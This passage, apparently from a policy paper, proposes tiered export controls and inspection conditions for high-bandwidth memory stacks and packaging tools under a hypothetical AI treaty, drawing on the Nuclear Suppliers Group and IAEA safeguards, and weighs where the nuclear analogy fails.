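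Grinders are a poor candidate for either list. Disco of Japan is the leading maker, and its customers thin wafers for all sorts of chips. HBM dies are very thin, but so are the flash dies that manufacturers stack inside phones and memory cards, so a thickness limit would cover both.

Temporary bonders fix a fragile wafer to a carrier before grinding. A licensing officer could not tell from any single figure on a bonder's data sheet that it was suitable for HBM, because the thickness a factory can reach also depends on its adhesive, carrier and grinder. Power-chip factories need to support thin wafers too. These problems outweigh the advantage of a smaller market, in which EV Group, SUSS of Germany and Tokyo Electron of Japan are among the main makers. Negotiators should leave grinders and temporary bonders off the list, and treat an order for both from a new memory plant as a reason to apply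 the catch-all control.

### Lithography and plating for interposers

Interposer wiring is coarse enough for fairly old lithography machines to make. Zhang and colleagues note that ASML shipped its first scanner for packaging, the XT:260, in the third quarter of 2025. It uses i-line light, an ultraviolet wavelength that chip factories have used for decades. Canon of Japan also sells i-line machines for packaging, and used ones from chip factories are available. Phone chips and many other products need similar wiring.

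A treaty that controlled only machines with an unusually large exposure area would leave out older machines that can also make large interposers. TSMC's largest packages are several times bigger than a normal exposure, and a large-area machine makes interposers of that size more convenient to produce. But a manufacturer can also use an older machine to print several neighbouring areas and join their wiring at the edges.

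Copper plating poses a different problem, because a performance limit would partly measure the customer's chemistry instead of the exporter's machine. Equipment makers advertise how narrow and deep a hole their machines can fill, a measure similar to the limit for TSV etchers. But filling a hole without voids depends heavily on the chemicals in the plating bath, which the customer can change after delivery. Makers include Lam Research, Applied Materials and Ebara of Japan, and chip factories use plating for everything from internal wiring to the solder bumps on phone chips.

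Neither kind of interposer tool is controllable enough for the dual-use list. The gap is less serious because an interposer is of little use for AI chips without HBM to put on it.

### A draft entry for bonders

The NSG's machine-tool entry is a good pattern for bonders because it covers general machines through their measured accuracy. An equivalent entry might read:

> This entry covers die bonders that, according to the maker's specifications, a user can equip for thermocompression or hybrid bonding, and that have both a placement error of less than 3 micrometres and a dry-cycle rate of 500 dies an hour or more. Placement error is measured at the worst corner of the die and at three standard deviations, with all available corrections applied. The test method is glass-on-glass, with the machine placing 200 glass dies across a glass wafer 300 millimetres wide at its fastest production setting.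 The entry does not cover machines limited to mounting lasers, lenses and other optical parts.

The words "can equip" are modelled on the machine-tool entry. A bonder set up at the factory for ordinary substrates would still need a licence if its specifications allowed it to be converted for HBM stacking.

Makers already test hybrid bonders with glass, since a camera can look through it and compare the alignment marks on the die and the wafer. Besi gives its 100-nanometre figure for glass on glass at the worst corner. The corner matters because a centred die can still be slightly twisted. On a die measuring 12.8 by 11 millimetres, a twist of a hundredth of a degree moves the corner by about 1.5 micrometres, half the proposed limit. A treaty would need a more detailed test procedure. Negotiators could adapt IPC-9850, a standard from the electronics association IPC for testing machines that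 place parts on circuit boards.

The entry has to specify accuracy at three standard deviations, a range that contains 99.7 percent of placement errors if they follow a normal distribution. Otherwise, makers could choose the figure that suits them. Besi's thermocompression bonder is accurate to 2 micrometres at three standard deviations, but Besi could truthfully describe the same machine as accurate to 4 micrometres at six standard deviations and so escape the limit.

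A limit of 3 micrometres would separate thermocompression bonders, at 2, from ordinary flip-chip machines, at 5. A limit of "less than 2" would miss machines that achieve exactly 2. As with machine tools, the authorities could accept an average from five machines of a model. They could also require the maker of any model between 3 and 4 micrometres to confirm its figure every 18 months.

A threshold based on accuracy alone would also cover laboratory equipment. The Electronic Packaging Laboratory's *Manual Flip Chip Bonder* describes a hand-operated university machine that is accurate to 0.5 micrometres, four times better than Besi's production bonder. The rate requirement excludes this machine, which would take a very long time to build an AI chip industry's memory. Rate is a better second parameter than the distance between connections, which largely repeats accuracy because joining closer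 connections requires a more accurate machine.

### Trying the entry on real machines

Three production bonders, one optics bonder, one laboratory machine and one ordinary flip-chip bonder give the following results on their makers' and owners' figures.

| Machine | Stated accuracy | Stated rate, dies an hour | Does the entry cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besi 8800 TC advanced (thermocompression) | ±2 µm | Up to 1,000 | Yes |
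| ASMPT FIREBIRD (thermocompression) | ±2 µm | Not given; handling takes under 2 seconds | Almost certainly |
| Besi 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC (hybrid) | 0.1 µm | Up to 2,000, dry cycle | Yes |
| ASMPT AMICRA NANO (hybrid, for optics) | ±0.2 µm | 200–400 | Probably not |
| FINEPLACER lambda (manual, laboratory) | 0.5 µm | Operated by hand | No |
| Besi 8800 FC QUANTUM advanced (flip-chip) | ±5 µm | Up to 10,000 | No |

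ASMPT's *FIREBIRD TCB* gives only the machine's dry cycle time, which includes handling but not heating. At under 2 seconds per die, the machine would handle more than 1,800 dies an hour if it didn't stop to heat anything.

The hybrid bonder shows why the entry has to use a dry cycle. Zhang and colleagues found that today's die-to-wafer machines finish at most about one wafer an hour in actual use. A wafer holds roughly 450 dies the size of an HBM4 stack, so a machine advertised at 2,000 dies an hour might place only 450. If the entry used actual output, the most accurate machine in the table could fall below the limit of 500.

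The optics bonder is hard to classify. According to I-Connect007's *ASMPT*, it uses hybrid bonding, picks dies from wafers and serves customers who make many different products in small quantities. Its rate of 200 to 400 an hour may include bonding time, in which case a dry-cycle test could put it above 500. The exemption wouldn't cover it, because the machine isn't physically limited to optical parts. Its maker would then need licences for sales that have little to do with AI chips. Most should be easy to approve from an end-use statement, but a treaty that delayed every optics factory would lose some support.

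A maker could also slow a fast bonder in software to get under the rate limit. An AI treaty could list the software keys that unlock the full speed, as the NSG does for frequency changers. A buyer could instead order more slow machines, using 125 bonders that each place 400 dies an hour to match 50 that each place 1,000. A single order for 125 optics bonders would stand out, but it might go unnoticed if split among ten front companies.

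### Proposed tiers

Machines sold separately fit the dual-use tier, but a supplier could sell a complete HBM stacking line as one project, including the bonders, recipes, test equipment and training. Like the heavy water systems in the NSG's notes, a complete line could meet the EDP test even if no machine in it does. It would also give the buyer a continuing supply of memory, so it belongs in the strict tier.

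The table is an exercise, not a summary of any published proposal. "Unlisted" means that only a catch-all control would apply.

| Item | Proposed tier | Parameter or test | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | Trigger list, counted by quantity | Density above 2 GB/s per mm² | HBM could find a mass market outside AI |
| Complete HBM stacking line | Trigger list | Designed as a system for HBM | The buyer can order the machines separately |
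| Thermocompression bonders | Dual-use list | Error under 3 µm and at least 500 dies an hour | Makers of ordinary assembly machines can enter the market |
| Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders | Dual-use list | Same as for thermocompression bonders | HBM makers may not adopt them |
| Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonders | Unlisted | None yet | DRAM makers may soon use them |
| Flip-chip bonders and reflow ovens | Unlisted | None | They may be good enough for older HBM |
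| TSV etchers | Dual-use list | American limits, measured on a standard test hole | China has its own makers |
| Grinders and temporary bonders | Unlisted | None | HBM production depends on them |
| Interposer lithography | Unlisted | None | A state could build interposers without attracting attention |
| Copper plating machines | Unlisted | None | Performance depends partly on the customer's chemicals |

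## What conditions could an AI treaty attach to each tier, and who would check them?

The nuclear trigger list works because the IAEA can carry out the safeguards it requires. No international agency inspects memory plants or packaging sites, so an AI treaty that copied only the NSG's lists would have no existing safeguards to require. Negotiators would also have to write the inspection rules and create an inspectorate. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this work, but none appears to set different conditions for each of two lists, as the NSG does.

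### What the proposals contain

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include tracking chip production, but only two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. One of the two, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would create a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate monitoring of AI chip production, from making HBM and processor dies through testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that inspectors can't track would have to stop producing AI chips until they can track it. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips.

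The draft sets stricter rules for selling chipmaking machines than for selling chips. Members could normally expect approval to sell finished AI chips to one another. The Executive Council would have to approve sales of AI chipmaking equipment unanimously, after considering whether the buyer might divert the machine or leave the treaty. Buyers outside the treaty would normally be refused both. Scher and colleagues explain that the rules differ because chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep supplying a country with new ones for many.

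This reasoning resembles the NSG's restraint on enrichment plants, but the draft applies it to a much wider range of goods. Its definition of AI chipmaking equipment includes lithography, deposition, etching, testing and packaging tools, so an ordinary flip-chip bonder could need the same unanimous decision as a complete HBM factory. The draft leaves other advanced chipmaking equipment unrestricted between members. Whether a machine is restricted between them therefore depends on whether it counts as AI equipment, and most packaging machines can be used for both AI chips and other chips.

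The draft has detailed accounting rules for finished chips. Members would register their larger clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, they would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage their parts without permission. The draft has no comparable rules for loose memory stacks, but most of the chip rules would suit them well.

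The other proposal with equipment controls comes from Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They suggest a register of regulated goods in three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** core manufacturing and design tools, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and chip design software.
- **Tier 2:** critical components and consumables, such as photomasks and very pure gases.
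- **Tier 3:** advanced packaging equipment, including both kinds of hybrid bonder and the equipment for HBM and CoWoS.

This is the closest published match to the sorting attempted here, but its tiers group goods by type and all carry the same conditions. Companies would declare the goods and keep tamper-resistant records of transfers, and inspectors would audit suppliers and factories. Someone who diverted a photomask or a bonder could lose access to more regulated goods. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose a worldwide register of chip production and compare it to the NSG. The comparison is loose, because the NSG doesn't keep a register of what its members' factories produce.

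*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) comes closest to a trigger condition. Under its proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to comply with its safeguards. A country that failed could qualify later by correcting the problem. The plan starts with a chip registry, to which as few as six companies would report, and later adds random audits. It mainly covers finished chips, though Belfield would extend it to the very advanced equipment needed to make them.

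*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that firms document every transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain, and that inspectors audit inventories at chip plants. It also describes shared export controls under which an international authority would license AI chips and major components. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) names the NSG as a model for controlling chips and the components used to make them.

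### Conditions for each tier

The following conditions are an exercise that combines these proposals with the NSG's rules.

| | HBM stacks | Complete HBM stacking line | Listed bonders and TSV etchers | Unlisted tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | The buyer's country accepts inspection of every site that stacks, stores or packages HBM | The same, plus unanimous approval by the treaty's council | End-use statement with the machine's address | Licence only if there are signs of undeclared HBM or packaging work |
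| Normal decision | Approval | Case by case | Approval unless another member objects in time | No licence |
| After delivery | Running count by serial number | Regular inspection, and a count of the stacks it makes | Notice before relocation, and occasional visits | None |
| Resale | Supplier's consent | Supplier's and council's consent | Supplier's consent | Free |

For stacks, the strict tier would place strict conditions on the importing country but light ones on each sale, as the trigger list does. Resale would require consent only for loose stacks, including any made on an imported line, because the treaty's rules on moving chips would cover stacks in recorded AI chips.

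Negotiators would have to decide what to do about existing contracts. The IAEA's 2016 text exempts from the full-scope condition any agreement that a supplier signed before 3 April 1992, or before it joined if that was later. China relied on this kind of exemption for its reactor sales to Pakistan. HBM makers negotiate sales a year ahead, so a similar clause could leave a year's supply outside the treaty. A safer rule would apply the conditions to every shipment after a fixed date, regardless of when the parties signed the contract.

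A complete stacking line needs stricter conditions. Suppliers of enrichment plants are supposed to consult the IAEA about the design before construction starts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using a related IAEA practice for data centres, in which inspectors check a building against its plans, partly during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Inspectors could do the same at an HBM plant. The supplier could also keep the bonding recipes secret, as in a "black box" enrichment sale, although the buyer's engineers would probably work out many of the settings eventually.

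The NSG also links its two lists. It urges members to show particular restraint in supplying sensitive plants to a country if more than one member has an active dual-use refusal against organisations there. An AI treaty could likewise urge caution about selling a country a whole line if two governments had each refused to sell bonders to companies there.

For single bonders and etchers, the end-use statement should name the product, the building and the machine's serial number. The owner could give 14 days' notice before moving the machine, the period the draft agreement sets for chips. The right to visit would go beyond the NSG's common standard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that today's chip export controls depend on governments being able to verify end use after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Visits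 are a simple way to provide some of that ability. The visitor could also compare the machine's production log with the owner's statement. A bonder that had placed 1.2 million memory dies would have made up to 100,000 stacks of 12, which would be hard to explain at a plant whose owner claimed to make phone chips. The owner could falsify the log, so it would only be supporting evidence.

The declarations would also make the catch-all control easier to use. An exporter of grinders could first check the delivery address against the list of declared HBM sites. If a company wanted a grinder and a temporary bonder for very thin memory wafers at an address not on the list, the exporter would have to apply for a licence.

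### Reviewing sales jointly

Iran's procurement channel is the best precedent for examining dual-use sales under a treaty. The UN Security Council created it in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement. A government that wanted to let a company sell Iran an item on either NSG list submitted a proposal. A working group of the parties to the agreement, including Iran, normally had 20 working days to review it. If nobody objected, the proposal went to the Security Council with a recommendation to approve it. Iran agreed to let the IAEA visit the places where it would use trigger-list items, and to let the exporting government check how it used dual-use items.

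The channel opened in January 2016 and handled only a few dozen proposals in its first years, most of which it approved. The low number is hard to interpret because American sanctions and cautious banks discouraged even trade that the channel would have approved, and the channel could review only the sales that governments submitted. The United States left the agreement in 2018, but the remaining parties kept the channel going. In September 2025, the month before the resolution was due to expire, France, Germany and the United Kingdom used a procedure in it to restore earlier UN sanctions, which ended the channel. Iran, Russia and China disputed that this was valid.

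An AI treaty could copy the deadline and the rule that silence means consent. The workload looks manageable for thermocompression bonders, since makers probably sell fewer than 400 a year and often several to one customer. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require the Executive Council to decide unanimously on every etcher and bonder, which would be much slower and would give each council member a veto over its rivals' factories. That procedure would be better reserved for complete stacking lines. Governments could still object during review by a working group, so they should have to give a written reason related to diversion. Otherwise a government could block a sale to help its own toolmakers.

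The channel's end also shows the danger of tying reviews to one political bargain. Promises about a machine should remain in force for as long as the machine works, even if the treaty ends. The draft agreement goes further by requiring a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and cooperate in removing its chipmaking equipment or making it permanently unusable. The state might refuse, but the other members would at least have a clear violation to respond to.

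### Servicing and spare parts

Suppliers could use maintenance to check on machines after the sale. Under the IAEA's 2019 text, approval of a dual-use item automatically covers maintenance technology and software. This is convenient for honest buyers, but suppliers lose a chance to confirm that the machine is still where it should be.

An AI treaty could keep the automatic approval on the condition that a service engineer reads the bonder's serial number, confirms its address and reports any difference to the exporting government. Makers would send important spare parts only to declared addresses and collect the worn ones, so a customer couldn't order extras for a hidden machine. If the owner moved a bonder without notice, the maker would stop support until inspectors found it.

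Suspending service would work best in a machine's first years, when the buyer depends most on the maker. Later, local firms may learn to repair it, and broken machines can supply parts. A supplier could also misuse this power. Hanmi withdrew its engineers from SK hynix in 2025, apparently over a commercial dispute, which suggests how much pressure a toolmaker can apply. The treaty should prohibit members from suspending service except for a violation that the technical body has confirmed. Otherwise buyers would have good reason to develop their own bonders as fast as possible.

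### What a stack count can reveal

Suppose a declared packaging plant makes AI chips with eight HBM stacks each. It reports these figures, invented for this example, for three months, and inspectors then count what is left.

| | Stacks |
|---|---|
| In stock at the start | 5,000 |
| Received from memory makers | 100,000 |
| Shipped, in 11,800 packages | 94,400 |
| Scrapped, in 200 packages | 1,600 |
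| Should remain | 9,000 |
| Inspectors find | 8,960 |

The plant is 40 stacks short, enough for five chips. The memory makers' shipping records may show that a maker never sent them, which would mean the plant's receipts are wrong. If the maker did send them, the count can't show whether someone stole the stacks, broke them without reporting it or misplaced them.

Forty stacks are 0.04 percent of the quarter's receipts, far below the 1 percent discrepancy that raises a red flag under License Exception HBM. Whether a loss that small matters depends on the treaty's other limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that five chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 would need more than six years to perform the 10²⁴ operations above which the draft bans training runs. But the draft also requires monitoring of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A typical HBM4 stack of 12 dies holds 36 gigabytes,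 so 40 stacks hold 1,440 and could supply the memory for a cluster that the owner would have to declare.

A plant could conceal a much larger diversion even if its balance showed nothing missing. Suppose only 100 packages actually failed and the plant kept the 800 good stacks it reported as scrap. The reported failure rate of 1.7 percent would look normal, since TSMC loses up to 2 percent in its mature process. The plant would have enough memory for 100 secret chips, which could reach the training limit in about 117 days at the H100's speed.

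Inspectors could look for such fraud by testing a random sample of the scrap the plant must keep. If 100 of the 200 scrapped packages contained blank silicon instead of memory, a sample of seven would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one fake. Small frauds are harder to catch. If only five of the 200 were fake, a sample of 20 would have about a 41 percent chance of including one, and inspectors would have to test 90 to reach 95 percent.

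Testing is also difficult, because resin covers the stacks and a broken one may not respond to an electronic check. A dishonest plant could fill its scrap store with real stacks that had already failed at the memory maker, so inspectors would have to account for those too. There may be many of them. If each of the 12 joins in a stack succeeds 99 percent of the time, the share of good stacks is

0.99¹² ≈ 89 percent,

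and a maker would produce almost 13,000 rejects for every 100,000 good stacks. The memory plant might therefore be a better place to hide a diversion than the packaging plant.

The plant could also cheat while keeping both the balance and the scrap in order, by shipping all 11,800 packages with seven working stacks and one blank but recording eight working stacks in each. It would gain 11,800 stacks, enough for 1,475 chips. Those chips could reach the training limit in about eight days, again assuming they run at the H100's speed. An honest customer would notice the missing memory immediately, so the plant would need the customer's help. Inspectors at the data centre could catch them both by comparing each chip's measured memory with the packager's record.

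Even an accurate balance covers only declared stacks at declared sites. If a memory maker secretly sent stacks to an unknown plant, both companies' official records could still agree. Finding that plant would take intelligence, whistleblowers or a short-notice inspection. The count also can't show how anyone uses the finished chips.

### Who could do the inspecting

The NSG couldn't do this work, since it has no formal secretariat and leaves licensing to its members. The IAEA has relevant experience. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities and uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But its mandate is atomic energy, and its radiation sensors wouldn't detect an HBM stack. It could share its procedures and train staff while governments set up a separate body.

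The Coalition Technical Body in the draft agreement is the most suitable model. It would have a division for chip tracking and manufacturing safeguards, under a director-general whom the Executive Council appoints for four years. Belfield instead imagines an agency that grows out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, but testing AI models is poor preparation for counting parts in a factory. Under either design, national governments would still license exports, and the new body would inspect sites and keep records.

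The accounting would begin without a reliable starting inventory. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Loose stacks are probably harder to trace, because they are small and most companies that hold them don't publish their stocks. If a country left a million stacks out of its first declaration, every later balance could add up and still miss them.

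Skilled inspectors would be scarce too. Most people who can tell whether a scrap rate is plausible work for the companies they would have to inspect, and those companies treat their failure rates as trade secrets. Keeping two inspectors at a site around the clock takes about ten people, allowing for shifts, leave and training, so 30 sites would need about 300. Belfield notes that the IAEA took 13 years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement. An AI body could borrow from that agreement, but it would have to develop its own tests for HBM.

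Inspectors would need access to Taiwan because TSMC does most of the world's CoWoS packaging. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI chips.

The body would have the least power over its most powerful members. Under the draft, the Executive Council must unanimously approve any challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft bases these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. An AI treaty should copy that rule as well. The draft partly makes up for the veto by giving both countries all the body's data for their own intelligence work.

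A challenged country would have 24 hours to open the site, during which officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Those searches might stop someone from removing a bonder, but a worker could carry out 40 HBM4 stacks in a pocket, since side by side they cover about the area of a playing card. For memory, having inspectors inside the declared plants from the start would be more useful. In the treaty's first months, they could count and seal the loose stacks at the three main memory makers and the largest packaging plants, while national authorities compiled the register of bonders from their makers' sales records.

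## Where does the nuclear comparison break down?

Nuclear inspectors have an agreed figure for how much plutonium is dangerous. There is no such figure for AI, so counting a country's loose memory stacks shows how many it holds but not how many would be dangerous. This is one of several reasons critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether.

The dispute became prominent in 2023, when OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an agency for AI like the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, replied that AI and nuclear technology are too different for this to work well. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a fuller case, arguing that AI has uses throughout the economy, that no AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and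 that AI's strategic value grows gradually, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't.

However, Baker (2023) concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying an AI treaty would be ones that governments have already managed in nuclear arms control. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

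Many of the critics' objections concern software, which anyone can copy and inspectors can't see. These objections apply less to memory stacks and bonders, which are physical objects that only a few companies make. But hardware differs from nuclear material in other ways.

### How many chips would be dangerous?

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of each nuclear material. The agency defines this as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in processing (quoted in Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), and 75 kilograms for uranium-235 in uranium below that level. Inspectors aim to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity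 between visits.

AI has no such figure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets no precise limit on chips because no particular number is known to be especially significant. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would ban training runs above a set number of operations, but the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. The table converts these limits into hardware, assuming that every chip has eight HBM stacks and runs at the full speed of an Nvidia H100 for 100 days. Chips run below full speed in real training, so more of them would be needed.

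| Training limit, in operations | Proposals that use it | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | HBM stacks in those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 117 | About 940 |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 1,170 | About 9,400 |
| 10²⁷ | 2 | 117,000 | About 940,000 |

Training the largest AI models takes far more hardware than the lower limits would allow. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would keep more than 58,000 H100s running at full speed for 100 days.

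A small leak matters less for chips than for plutonium because a large run needs so many chips. With eight-stack chips, a cluster the size of Meta's would contain about 131,000 stacks. If a packaging plant lost 40 stacks, that would be 0.03 percent of the total, and the same share of the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium is about 2.4 grams. Whoever took the stacks would also gain very little, because the value of AI increases gradually with performance. This gradual increase makes the inspectors' job easier, although AI Frontiers presents it as a reason to reject the nuclear comparison.

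How much easier this is depends on the training limit. Suppose a plant receives 100,000 stacks a quarter and somebody diverts 1 percent of them, the discrepancy that counts as a red flag under the American exception for older memory. After one quarter, the thief would have enough memory for 125 chips, which could exceed the lowest limit in just over three months. To exceed the highest limit, the thief would have to keep stealing at that rate for more than 200 years. Negotiators therefore have to settle on a training limit before they can decide how accurate the stack count must be.

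Chips also differ from plutonium in that extra time can make up for a shortage. A kilogram of plutonium never becomes a bomb, but 12 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three years. This matters only for the low compute limits, since the chips would be obsolete long before they reached the higher ones.

Small leaks of chips can also add up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a state that hides several clusters of 5,000 chips in different places, where satellites might not find them, and trains one model across all of them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s is usually recognisable from above because it has far more cooling equipment than other buildings of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. It would be risky to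 accept a loose count at the packaging plant in the hope of finding the missing chips later.

Hardware controls also become less effective once a model is trained. A significant quantity of plutonium is enough for roughly one bomb, but a state can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it owns, or publish it. Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel. Controls on memory would still limit how many copies a state could run at once.

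Some critics also argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* replies that most nuclear proliferation crises were disagreements about where that line lay, and that governments had to negotiate it. This reply is convincing because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and weapons material, and governments still agreed on 20 percent as the boundary for highly enriched uranium.

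AI lacks a fixed threshold. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, points out that a significant quantity of computing power will always be "a moving target", because better algorithms reduce the amount a developer needs. The IAEA's experience suggests that revising the threshold would be difficult. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore explains that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and the cost makes any change politically charged. The parties to an AI treaty would face the same argument over its threshold every few years.

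### Memory changes faster than the lists

The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, so an old list entry can still describe a relevant machine. HBM, by contrast, has gone through four new generations since HBM2 appeared in 2016, about one every two and a half years. Samsung had shipped samples of HBM4's successor, HBM4E, by July 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Bonder makers release new machines to keep pace, and they may have to switch to hybrid bonding within a few generations.

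The NSG's last full review of its lists took three years, and the United States took more than four years to adopt some later changes. An entry that took as long at both stages would take effect about seven years late, by which time memory would have advanced almost three generations. This is close to a worst case, since members can also agree on smaller amendments every year. But an outdated entry can stay on the lists because nobody refers it to the NSG's technical experts.

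Slow revision is fairly safe when an entry sets a minimum performance figure, because better products remain covered. HBM4 exceeds the American limit on memory bandwidth density sevenfold, so the entry would also cover a faster successor. An old figure is more likely to cover too much than too little. If makers of cheap assembly machines improved their accuracy and added thermocompression, for example, a bonder entry written in 2026 could eventually require licences for the machines used in ordinary phone factories.

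Entries that name a technique are less reliable, because engineers may switch to another one. A control on interposers misses packages that use silicon bridges, and a control on stacked DRAM would miss stacks of other kinds of memory. For these entries, a delay of several years in updating them would leave a real gap.

Scheduled reviews would help with both problems. A treaty's technical body could check every entry annually against the products on sale, and again whenever a maker sent customers samples of a new generation. Samples usually go out months before mass production, which would give negotiators some warning. But a schedule only guarantees a discussion, and under the NSG's consensus rule one government could still block any change.

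The IAEA's history suggests a way around this. Baker found that the agency could make some changes by majority vote, such as using new technology in inspections. Changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still apply in fewer countries. An AI treaty could therefore set the categories of controlled goods in its main text and put the numerical thresholds in an annex that the technical body could change by a two-thirds vote. Governments would probably accept this more readily if the vote could only adjust existing entries, not add new kinds of machine.

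A relative threshold would update automatically. It might cover any memory with at least half the density of the densest stack in mass production. With HBM4 at about 14.5, the limit would be about 7.3, which would keep controls on HBM3E and remove controls on HBM2E. If the next generation reached 29, the limit would rise to 14.5, which would remove controls on HBM3E as well.

A memory limit set relative to the newest product would suit a government trying to stay ahead of a rival, because that government cares about the gap between them. It would suit an AI treaty badly, because an HBM3E stack can do just as much after a better one appears, and improved algorithms may let its owner do more with it. A treaty should keep absolute limits for memory and use the relative figure only to trigger a review whenever the newest product is twice as good as the one on which negotiators based the entry.

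### Equipment already in place

An export control can't recover machines that a buyer already owns, and it can't stop a country from making its own. AI Frontiers predicts that Chinese companies will eventually match today's chip suppliers, which would leave those suppliers with little to withhold.

China was still well behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2026 but had started to produce it. Reuters reported in October that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had sent samples of HBM3E to several Chinese AI chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only about 20 to 30 percent of its chips were usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK hynix, and in tests its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. These details come from two unnamed people, and SK hynix hadn't confirmed its figure. According to both sources, CXMT was going into production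 because its customers could get so little memory elsewhere.

The gap in yield may be easier to close than it looks. Suppose each stack has 12 dies, and every failure happens when the machine adds a layer. A yield of 25 percent then means that each layer succeeds about 89 percent of the time:

0.89¹² ≈ 25 percent

To reach a 70 percent yield, CXMT would need each layer to succeed about 97 percent of the time. This modest improvement at each step would nearly triple its output of good stacks from the same machines. Stacks also fail for other reasons, including bad dies and faulty testing, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly a poor yield can improve.

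CXMT is large enough to benefit from such an improvement, with 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. American restrictions on equipment hold it back, and the MATCH Act would probably slow it further.

Low yields would also make inspection harder. At a 25 percent yield, a plant makes three rejects for every good stack. A dishonest manager could hide good stacks among the rejects far more easily than at a plant with little waste. A new HBM producer would therefore need closer inspection than an experienced one, even though it made less memory.

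China's position in packaging tools is less clear. Chinese companies make or are developing etchers and hybrid-bonding tools, and Chinese memory plants have bought some thermocompression bonders from South Korea. A treaty that began by controlling new sales would not cover the bonders already bought, and even ten of them could stack the memory for tens of thousands of AI chips a year.

Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty whenever a country joins, and they start by asking it to declare what it has. Their record is mixed. Baker notes that Iraq ran part of its secret programme in buildings next to ones it had declared. Safeguards that include an Additional Protocol have had no known major failure, but the IAEA introduced the protocol only after the Iraqi case.

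Chinese memory production is a serious problem for American export controls but a smaller one for a treaty that includes China. Such a treaty would require CXMT, like SK hynix, to report its output and admit inspectors, but it wouldn't require China to depend on foreign memory. If China stayed out, every improvement in CXMT's yield would weaken the treaty.

The number of chips already in use is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been doubling every nine months. At that pace, each nine months of negotiation would roughly double the total computing power that inspectors had to find when the treaty began. If sales then kept growing under inspection, untracked chips would make up a shrinking share of the total. But if the treaty capped production, as the draft by Scher and colleagues allows, a hidden stock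 would remain important until its chips wore out.

### What would a buyer get in return?

The NPT gave countries a reason to accept inspection. Under what Kamel calls its "grand bargain", states without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them in exchange for a promise from the states that had them to share the peaceful benefits of the technology. The trigger list supplemented that bargain.

No government has offered anything similar for AI chips. Kamel argues that suppliers can't form an exclusive club like the NSG in isolation, and that controls on computing power would need a plan for sharing its benefits. The NSG's history partly supports him. The group's 2026 background paper, which the IAEA circulated, acknowledges that outsiders have accused it of trying to deprive them of nuclear technology and of imposing conditions they had no part in writing.

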